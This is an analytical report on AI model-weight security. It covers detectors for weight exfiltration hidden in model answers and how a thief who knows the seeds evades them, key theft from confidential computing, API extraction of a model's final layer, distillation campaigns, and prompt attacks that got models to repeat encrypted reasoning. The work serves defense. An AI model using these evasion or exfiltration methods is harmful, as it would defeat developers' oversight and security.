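Rinberg and colleagues left companies to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that this choice matters a great deal. They simulated thefts on four open models, beginning with an alarm that goes off at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. It gave a false alarm within 250 honest answers in at least 98% of runs. It also missed every theft by a thief who didn't know the seeds.

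The alarm failed because the 2025 method classifies a token as dangerous only if it does not match the seed and ranks well down the model's list of likely choices. The simulated thief chose only tokens near the top. This is also indirect evidence against screening for odd wording, since text built from the model's most likely tokens would, if anything, look unusually predictable.

The researchers' own alarm combines weak evidence from many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch of a given size, since large mismatches are harder to blame on rounding. The evidence score starts at 1, and after each answer the verifier multiplies it by:

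1 + λ × (A − q)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. Suppose *q* is 5% and λ is 10. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 10.5, and an answer without one halves it. If 5% of honest answers contain a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average.

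The verifier averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This threshold limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee assumes that customers' prompts and the company's equipment stay similar to those used for calibration.

| What the simulated thief knew | Model | Hidden bits per token | Thefts detected within 250 answers |
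| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not the seeds | All four | 0.10 to 0.18 | 100%, typically after 6 to 14 answers |
| The seeds | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| | | 0.036 | 100% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| | | 0.026 | 100% |
| | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

None of the honest runs set off the new alarm. A thief who knows the seeds can still evade it by hiding data only where two tokens were almost tied, which is where honest mismatches usually occur. This evasion worked best on the two mixture-of-experts models, which produce three to four times as many honest mismatches as the others. A possible cause is that tiny rounding differences send tokens to different parts of these models, though Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models can't establish the cause. Many large models have this design, so the weaker results on these two may be the more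 relevant ones.

The failures look less serious given the amounts of data involved. In 250 answers, the thief on Qwen3-30B-A3B had removed less than 300 bytes, and removing even a heavily compressed frontier model would take hundreds of millions of times as many answers. A company could also calibrate the alarm on millions of honest answers instead of 125, which would give a tighter estimate of *q* and make it possible to detect a smaller excess. But a 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, so a thief could remove one, or a short algorithmic insight, before the alarm had collected much evidence.

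### From small models to a frontier service

DeepSeek's figure of 168 billion output tokens a day can be used to estimate how compression and checking might combine. A service of that size would leak at most about 640 megabytes a day at 0.03 hidden bits per token, the rate that escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives the time needed to steal DeepSeek-V3 at that rate. It includes the 0.2% share of users that Brown and colleagues think could be fake without attracting attention, because a thief usually has to receive the answers as well as tamper with them.

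| Share of answers the thief can tamper with and read | 4-bit copy (335 GB) | 1-bit copy (84 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 17 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 14 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.2% | 720 years | 180 years |

With answers compressed to 1 bit per token and no checking, a thief who controlled the whole service could remove the 4-bit copy in 16 days. Checking therefore makes the theft take about 33 times as long, while compressing the copy from 4 bits to 1 cuts the time by a factor of four. For text, checking restores more of the protection that size gives than compression removes, as long as the verification server stays secure. A cap on total output gives a weaker limit but doesn't depend on the server's security.

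Theft may be harder to detect on larger commercial systems. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, and its answers branched at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machine. They attribute much of the difference to the hosted system's changing load and equipment. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran one request at a time, while a commercial server handles many together, so their honest mismatch rates may understate those of a busy service. However, their simulated thieves relied on the service to return the probabilities of several candidate tokens, which some interfaces, such as Anthropic's, don't provide.

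The compression results are even harder to extrapolate. Brown and colleagues tested abilities only in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and a multiple-choice exam may not reveal damage to a model's ability to reason at length or act as an agent. Developers train frontier models for such tasks with their own methods and data, so a thief might not be able to restore those abilities with public text. But the thief might have more computing power and better data than the researchers used.

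The checking experiments also covered only text, so a company can't rely on their results if the machines holding its weights generate images, speech or video.

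## Experiments on attacks that do not need the stored file

An upload limit works because a thief has to move a huge file past it, but some attacks don't require moving that file. A thief can target the short keys that protect the weights, calculate some of the weights from the model's answers, or train an imitation on those answers. The size of the weights helps the defender much more against some of these attacks than against others.

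### Stealing a key instead of the file

Confidential computing, which isolates a running program from the rest of the server, is the main protection for weights in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips it covers the weights in the main processor, in the AI chip's memory and on the links between them. The protection depends on secret keys that the hardware uses to sign a record of the software it has loaded. The system that supplies the weights releases the weights only if the signature and the record are correct. A thief with a signing key can therefore make an unprotected machine appear protected.

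In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed how to extract such keys from Intel and AMD server processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek reported, because the attacker has to fit a device between the processor and its memory. The device costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). It captures only encrypted data, but identical data can look identical after encryption. If the memory holds only a few likely values, an attacker can gradually build a dictionary that matches each encrypted value to the original.

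Some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies partly on the main processor, so that AI programs could run with no protection.

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because its product is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position, which Intel had also taken after two similar attacks on its older processors, one of them developed by the TEE.fail researchers. These products therefore don't meet RAND's conditions for SL4.

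How much TEE.fail matters depends on who has physical access to the machines. If a company keeps its servers in its own guarded building, an attacker would find it much harder to get a device inside than to pay for it. But a company that rents servers, or lets a partner run its model, uses confidential computing largely to avoid having to trust the building's owner, and that owner's staff have the access the attack requires.

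*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's Milan processors that uses only software and needs no physical access. Milan was the first generation with AMD's current form of confidential computing. The researchers ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip and extracted the secret seed used to derive its signing keys. An attacker with that seed can make outdated, vulnerable firmware pass for the latest version. The result covers one older generation of chips, which a careful company could stop using for its weights.

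In these attacks, a thief may need to take very little data. Under RAND's example cap for SL3, a one-terabyte file would take 285 years to send out, but a 32-byte key would take a third of a second. If a thief had already copied an encrypted drive on its way to a new data centre, they could use a stolen signing key to trick the company's systems into releasing the drive's decryption key, and the size of the file would no longer protect it.

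Stealing a key defeats the encryption, but a thief without an encrypted copy still has to move the weights out of the data centre. If the impostor machine is outside, a terabyte has to reach it over the capped connection. If it is inside, the thief gets readable weights but still has to get them out, either over that connection or on a drive.

### What side channels have revealed

Researchers have used side channels to learn about AI models as well as keys. They reconstructed neural networks by monitoring the traffic between main processors, memory and AI chips before manufacturers encrypted it. Encryption has made this harder, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing. But a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data.

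Other experiments have recovered much less. In one from 2020, a program on the same server as a model could work out the sizes of the model's hidden layers, which are part of its architecture. Nvidia lets several customers share one AI chip by dividing it into partitions that should be isolated from each other. *PAGE404* (2026) reports two ways for a program in one partition to spy on the workloads in another, on hardware such as the GH200, which closely links an AI chip to a main processor. Nvidia acknowledged the findings. The attacks reveal what another customer is running, which is far less than the model's weights. A company can avoid this risk by not sharing its chips, which RAND already requires at SL3.

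Size does help against side channels, because the time needed to read a secret grows with its length. A channel that leaked 1,000 bits per second without errors would take about 250 years to reveal a one-terabyte model and a quarter of a second to reveal a 256-bit key. Shielding the keys is therefore more urgent for a defender with limited time.

### Calculating weights from a model's answers

Every answer a model gives depends on its weights, so a customer who asks enough questions might be able to work backwards. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this for one layer of several commercial models. They used a weakness in the model's last step, which turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

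scores = W × g(prompt)

Here *g(prompt)* is the list of internal numbers, and *W* is a table of weights with *l* rows and *h* columns. The vocabulary size, *l*, is normally much larger than the length of the internal list, *h*. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 8,192.

This means that the scores can't vary freely. If *h* were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of *W*, so any list could be made by mixing two independent ones. For LLaMA 65B, it takes 8,192 independent lists. An attacker can therefore find *h* by collecting lists of scores for random prompts until each new list is a mixture of those already collected. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the number of independent lists grew with each prompt up to 2,048, the model's true value of *h*, and then stopped.

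The same data reveal the weights in the last layer. The attacker puts the lists side by side in a table *Q* and applies singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that breaks a table down into its independent directions and their strengths:

Q = U × Σ × Vᵀ

U × Σ = W × G

The attacker can calculate *U* and *Σ*, and so learns *W* except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* table *G* that mixes the columns of *W*. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can determine *G* from the scores alone.

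Commercial services did not show customers all the scores, but some let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones. With enough queries, the researchers could reconstruct the rest. OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models. The researchers extracted the whole last layer of two small ones, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only *h*, for $200 and $800, and estimated that the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes.

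OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, all with drawbacks. A company could stop customers from adjusting scores, but some customers use that feature to keep answers in a required format. It could add random noise to the scores, but that makes them less useful. A milder option is to forbid customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

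The last layer is a small part of a large model, with 262 million weights in LLaMA 65B, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers before it, because the calculations between them are not simple multiplications that linear algebra can undo. Researchers had previously extracted whole networks, but only small ones of a simpler type. Those methods also need precise numerical inputs and outputs, while a language model takes in tokens and returns rounded results.

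A later theoretical paper, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), extends the idea by studying how to learn a model efficiently from queries when the model's probabilities have a simple underlying structure. This class of models includes hidden Markov models, which early language systems used. The paper doesn't attack a commercial model or provide a way to copy a modern model's weights layer by layer.

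Even if someone found such a way, the model's size would still be an obstacle. The 2024 attack needed about one score per weight and got about four scores per query. At that rate, a model with 500 billion parameters would take 125 billion queries, compared with fewer than 20 million for ada's last layer. A better method might need fewer queries, and one could exist even though nobody had found it by 2024. But the amount of information a thief must collect to get every weight would still grow with the model.

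### Distillation: copying abilities instead of weights

Most rivals don't need an exact copy of a model. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar answers. The student keeps its own architecture and ends up with different weights, but it gains some of the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

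In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more exchanges.

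Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much higher numbers. The last column of the table is an estimate of how much text the answers would contain, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) per answer and 4.5 bytes per token.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic counted | Estimated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 680 GB |
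| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 104 GB |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 54 GB |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 15 GB |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 2 GB |

Anthropic's June and September counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together. The counts also include exchanges that may never have become training data. For example, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

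### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic bases its attributions on evidence such as internet addresses, account data and, in one case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime says that distillation is common across the industry. That may be true, but it doesn't address the accusation that the companies used fake accounts.

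In September 2026, the US government made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and described DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. If they are right, DeepSeek's low costs owe less to its own algorithms than many people thought.

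The advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek did the distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reported that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and replied that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

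The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove distillation by testing the finished model. The White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests distillation, but a model can also pick up the name from Claude's answers on the public internet. And if Moonshot was passing some requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of the answers testers got from Moonshot's service might have come from Claude itself. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that Moonshot denied K3 came from distillation and that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence.

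It seems very likely that rivals have queried American models on a huge scale, since several companies and agencies report it independently, but it is much less certain how much the rivals' own models gained.

### Why size gives no protection here

The collections in the table range from an estimated 0.2% to 68% of the size of a one-terabyte model. Even the largest size does not stop a distiller, because the company sends the answers out on purpose. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, that would be less than 2% of the output of DeepSeek's service on the day in February 2025 for which DeepSeek published figures. An upload limit high enough to serve paying customers would therefore also allow a campaign of this size.

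Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could produce far-reaching gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Making the teacher ten times as large makes its file take ten times as long to steal, but it doesn't make the teacher's answers harder to copy or require ten times as many of them, because the student only has to imitate what the teacher does.

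Distillation gives an attacker less than the weights file would. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between *fidelity*, where a stolen model behaves like the original on every input, and *accuracy*, where it does about as well in some area. Distillation aims for accuracy, so the student may be much weaker on tasks that the prompts didn't cover. The distiller also needs a capable model to start from. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. The estimated 104 gigabytes of Moonshot's exchanges are less than 2% of that, and most of what K3 learned must have come from other data. Unlike a thief with the weights file, a distiller also needs the chips and engineers to train a model.

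Anthropic reports that its protections against misuse don't carry over to the student, while the student's dangerous abilities in biology or hacking can improve even when the teacher's answers hardly mention those subjects. A company that distills a model and publishes the student's weights could therefore enable some of the same misuse as theft would.

### Hidden reasoning as a target

A model's private reasoning is especially useful for training a student model, because it shows how the model reached its answer. Companies therefore often hide it or show customers only a summary. Some services encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request, so the company doesn't have to store it.

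In July 2026, attackers tried to expose OpenAI models' encrypted reasoning by copying it from one conversation and asking a model in another to write it out. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that it offered no hard evidence. OpenAI did not disclose how many of the requests succeeded.

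OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break the encryption. The service itself could decrypt the reasoning, so they only had to persuade a model to repeat it. Independent researchers had used a similar method on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. The method stopped working after they reported it. Keeping the reasoning inside the data centre, as Greenblatt proposed for upload limits, would remove the encrypted copy that these attacks start from, but the company would have to store the reasoning.

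### Why a company that sells answers can't fully stop distillation

Distillers buy the same product as other customers, and a single prompt asking for a careful data analysis looks harmless. A campaign is recognizable only from the pattern of tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. Distillers hide this pattern by going through resellers. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

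Stricter screening also flags honest customers. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 25,000 of them distillers, and its detector catches 99% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 25,000 distillers and 100,000 honest users. Companies can do better by looking at groups of accounts, but they still have to decide how to handle doubtful cases. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then pay for worse answers without knowing it.

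Some distillers don't need an account, because they can buy records of other people's conversations with the model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that this makes distillation hard to stop completely. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought such records from data vendors. Banning the original customer wouldn't recover the answers, which have already left the company's servers.

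Restricting what the model will do seems to work better. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to models it thought had weaker ones. Those safeguards also limit what honest security researchers can do with Fable. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Keeping a model private is probably the most reliable defence against distillation, but the company then gives up most of the income from selling it.

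## Recorded thefts and the abilities of state attackers

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. The public record of other thefts and leaks at AI companies is short and includes no confirmed case of a state stealing weights that a company was trying to keep secret.

### The known cases

| What got out | Company and date | Who took it, and how |
| --- | --- | --- |
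| Weights of the LLaMA models | Meta, March 2023 | An unknown person posted online a copy that Meta had shared with researchers. |
| Weights of an older model, in quantized form | Mistral, January 2024 | An employee of a customer with early access posted them online. |
| Know-how: staff discussions of AI designs | OpenAI, early 2023 | An outside hacker got into an internal forum. |
| Know-how: over 2,000 pages, mostly on AI chips and supercomputers | Google, 2022–23 | The engineer Linwei Ding uploaded them to a personal account. |
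| Business data: some customers' contact and account details | Anthropic, 2026 | AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got in through another company's software. |
| Nothing, as far as anyone has shown | OpenAI, 2026 | An engineer allegedly hid a recording device in an executive conference room, but pleaded not guilty. |

In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta offered four LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later anyone could download them. Together they had about 117 billion parameters, or 235 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Mistral's leaked model had 70 billion parameters, which take up only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Neither leak tests the argument that size makes weights easier to guard, because both companies had deliberately handed out complete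 copies.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had read OpenAI employees' discussions but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

According to US prosecutors, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them over about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes, so RAND's example SL3 cap of 400 kilobytes an hour would have delayed them by 15 hours.

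Cathedral said its agents reached Anthropic's salary records and internal messages in less than 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the intrusion exposed no weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. In the case of the arrested engineer, OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). A hidden recorder could capture an algorithmic insight but not a model's weights.

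Six cases are too few to show how often either kind of theft succeeds. They fit the claim that weights are easier to protect than algorithms, since no outsider is known to have broken in and taken weights. But the record would look the same if the people who steal weights were better at hiding it.

### Why secret thefts would be missing

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody published the files, but a spy agency would run a stolen model in private. RAND notes that most intrusions by well-resourced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that even after a discovery, governments often keep their losses classified and companies try to play theirs down.

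In 2016 an employee of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) copied many of its hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish the next year. An internal CIA task force estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. Even 180 gigabytes could hold a 4-bit copy of a model with 360 billion parameters. The task force conceded that the agency might still not have known about the loss if the data had gone to a hostile state instead of WikiLeaks.

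The lack of known state thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose each successful theft has a 10% chance of becoming public. After five thefts, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the public knew of none.

Some indirect evidence is more reassuring. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* noted that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation would also have had less reason to collect millions of Claude's answers if they already had its weights. But an intelligence service might have stolen weights without sharing them.

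### What a state adds to an attack

In 2024, RAND scored eight of the 38 attack vectors as probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND warns that many companies may not have considered these eight, because they don't matter when defending against weaker attackers. Criminals can attempt most of the other vectors, but a state can assign more people to them and combine several in one operation. To show the scale of state activity, RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

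States can stockpile zero-days and reuse them in several operations, so RAND cautions that the cost of finding or buying one overstates the cost of each attack. People regularly find new flaws in widely used software. OpenSSL, which helps encrypt much of the internet's traffic, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years.

Governments can also get zero-days in ways that others can't. According to Nevo, China requires researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. He added that a capable attacker can break into the systems people use to report flaws and learn of new ones before they are fixed. He considers AI software especially insecure, partly because companies build it in a hurry on top of large amounts of other people's code.

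A state can also bribe, blackmail or persuade employees. Nevo doubted that the head of an AI company could name 50 employees who each had at least a 98% chance of never stealing the weights. Even with 50 such people, and assuming that they act independently, the chance that at least one steals the weights is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

With 20 people, the risk is 33%. To keep it below 5% with 50 people, the company would need to be 99.9% sure of each one. This is a strong argument for letting very few people read the weights, as RAND recommends.

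Another method is to tamper with a supplier's products. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network software. Nevo said 18,000 organisations installed it and the hackers chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and several US government departments, for further attacks. Investigators attributed the operation to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The malware waited about two weeks before contacting its operators, who then controlled each intrusion by hand. They had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed.

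Spies can also intercept communications and unintended signals. Hackers whom US officials link to China got into at least eight American telecom and telecom infrastructure firms in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, according to CNA's *US official fighting Chinese telecom intrusions urges more encryption*. Unintended signals, called side channels, can reveal passwords and keys. Nevo described research in which malware on a phone identified a password from the sound of someone typing it on a nearby computer.

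Disconnecting a network from the internet makes an attack harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached the isolated control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on USB sticks, and damaged centrifuges there. The security company Symantec found that the worm used four zero-days, as well as two stolen certificates that made its files look legitimate. Many experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. An attacker can now buy a $180 USB cable that gives them wireless control of the computer it is plugged into.

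Finally, a government has legal and physical power over companies on its own soil. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and warns that protecting weights is much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against local organisations. Its list of attack vectors also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. A company that keeps a copy of its weights in a foreign data centre therefore has to trust the host country's government as well as the data centre's owner.

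### Where the size of the file helps

Size helps most when the thief has to get the weights past a working cap on outgoing data. SolarWinds provides a rough test because it shows that a state can go unnoticed for 14 months. At RAND's example SL4 cap of 5% of the file a year, an attacker could remove 58 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model in that time. That is less than, but close to, the two smallest targets considered so far, which are a quarter of a 4-bit copy (62.5 gigabytes) and a copy compressed 14-fold (71 gigabytes). A cap of 1% a year would let out only 12 gigabytes over the same period.

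Size helps much less against the other routes in the table, which again assumes a one-terabyte model.

| Route | What size does for the defender |
| --- | --- |
| Network leak past a working cap | Delays the theft by months or years |
| A disk carried out of the building | Adds minutes or hours of copying |
| An authorised copy diverted on its way to another site | Nothing, because the company has already made the copy |
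| A stolen encryption key | Nothing if the thief already has the encrypted file |
| A cap that the attacker can switch off | Adds minutes on a fast connection |
| Seizure of the machines by the local government | Nothing |

A portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte a second can store a terabyte in 17 minutes. A 100-terabyte model would take about 28 hours and several drives, so very large models are somewhat safer from a thief with brief access to a machine. An employee with regular access could copy even these models in stages. Searches, disabled ports and rules against being alone with the machines protect against physical theft far more than size does.

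A state could get an authorised copy by bribing a courier, swapping the drive or persuading someone to approve an extra copy. Encryption helps as long as the key travels separately and the thief can't get it.

A state could also attack the device that enforces the cap by tampering with it before delivery. If the cable behind the device could carry 10 gigabits a second, a terabyte could then leave in 13 minutes. This is why Greenblatt wanted several independent monitors and a cable too slow to carry that much data so quickly. RAND's call for SL5 hardware from extremely reliable suppliers addresses the same risk.

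The large size of model weights also helps defenders somewhat on isolated networks. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte and did its damage inside the plant, so its operators didn't have to get a large file out. To steal weights from a similar network, an attacker would have to get in and then get hundreds of gigabytes out. The weights could fit on a few USB sticks, but someone would have to carry them out.

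### How AI changes the grades of attacker

RAND assigned its scores in 2024 and warned that some could change substantially. AI that finds software flaws is one likely reason they would. Anthropic withheld the first version of its Mythos model from the public because it feared people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, according to Defense One (2026). Officials said the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was using Anthropic's technology to test the defences of American military networks. It was also evaluating how well the technology could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

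Hackers have used less capable models too. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people made a few important decisions, but only a few of the attacks succeeded. China's embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation". In October 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned more generally that hackers linked to China's government were combining automated and hands-on methods to target sensitive data.

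RAND's grades depend partly on how many specialists work on an attack. If software agents can do much of that work, a gang with an OC3 budget could carry out some attacks that used to require an OC4 operation. Cathedral's intrusion is a mild example, since a startup's agents got into an AI company's business systems in half a day. But a gang can't easily use AI to get legal cover, access to a telephone network or a spy who has worked at the target for years. The gap between criminals and states will therefore probably narrow most in software and least in physical operations and the use of human sources.

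States can use the same tools, so OC4 and OC5 operations should also become more capable. Defenders can use them too, to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers find them. Defenders have an advantage if they get the best models first, but they also have to install each fix, and an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody missed.

AI models that can find software flaws make upload limits more valuable relative to defences that depend on flawless software, because a simple device that counts data has little for them to exploit. The weights of such models are also more dangerous to lose, since a thief could use a model like Mythos to break into another company.

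### The December 2026 warnings about encryption

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said in a joint statement, published by the NSA, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

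OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail three days later. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in the joint statement that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both moved up plans to replace their own systems' encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. US agencies have until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

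Nobody has publicly named the affected methods. Experts pointed to 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way to protect internet traffic, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA, another older method, as a stopgap, so it presumably doesn't consider RSA at that size broken.

Press accounts differ on how serious the findings are. Gupta wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the companies had developed software that could break some encryption standards, which goes further than the official statements. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) cited experts who said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders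 can't tell which account is right.

Anthropic had also published papers that week on possible attacks against lattice cryptography, which some post-quantum standards use. It said these results had no practical consequences for today's systems, and the joint statement describes them as unrelated to the secret findings. The results are still a reason for caution, because a company that adopts the new standards may later have to replace those too.

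### What the warnings mean for stolen encrypted weights

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, a strategy that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". Whether this would work on model weights depends on what the thief copied.

Companies normally encrypt a large file with a symmetric method, which uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble the data. They often use public-key cryptography to agree on that key over a network or to encrypt it for delivery. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that quantum computers threaten public-key cryptography most. Grover's algorithm, the best known general quantum attack on symmetric encryption, reduces the work of guessing an *n*-bit key from about 2ⁿ steps to about 2^(n/2).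 A 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far too many to be practical.

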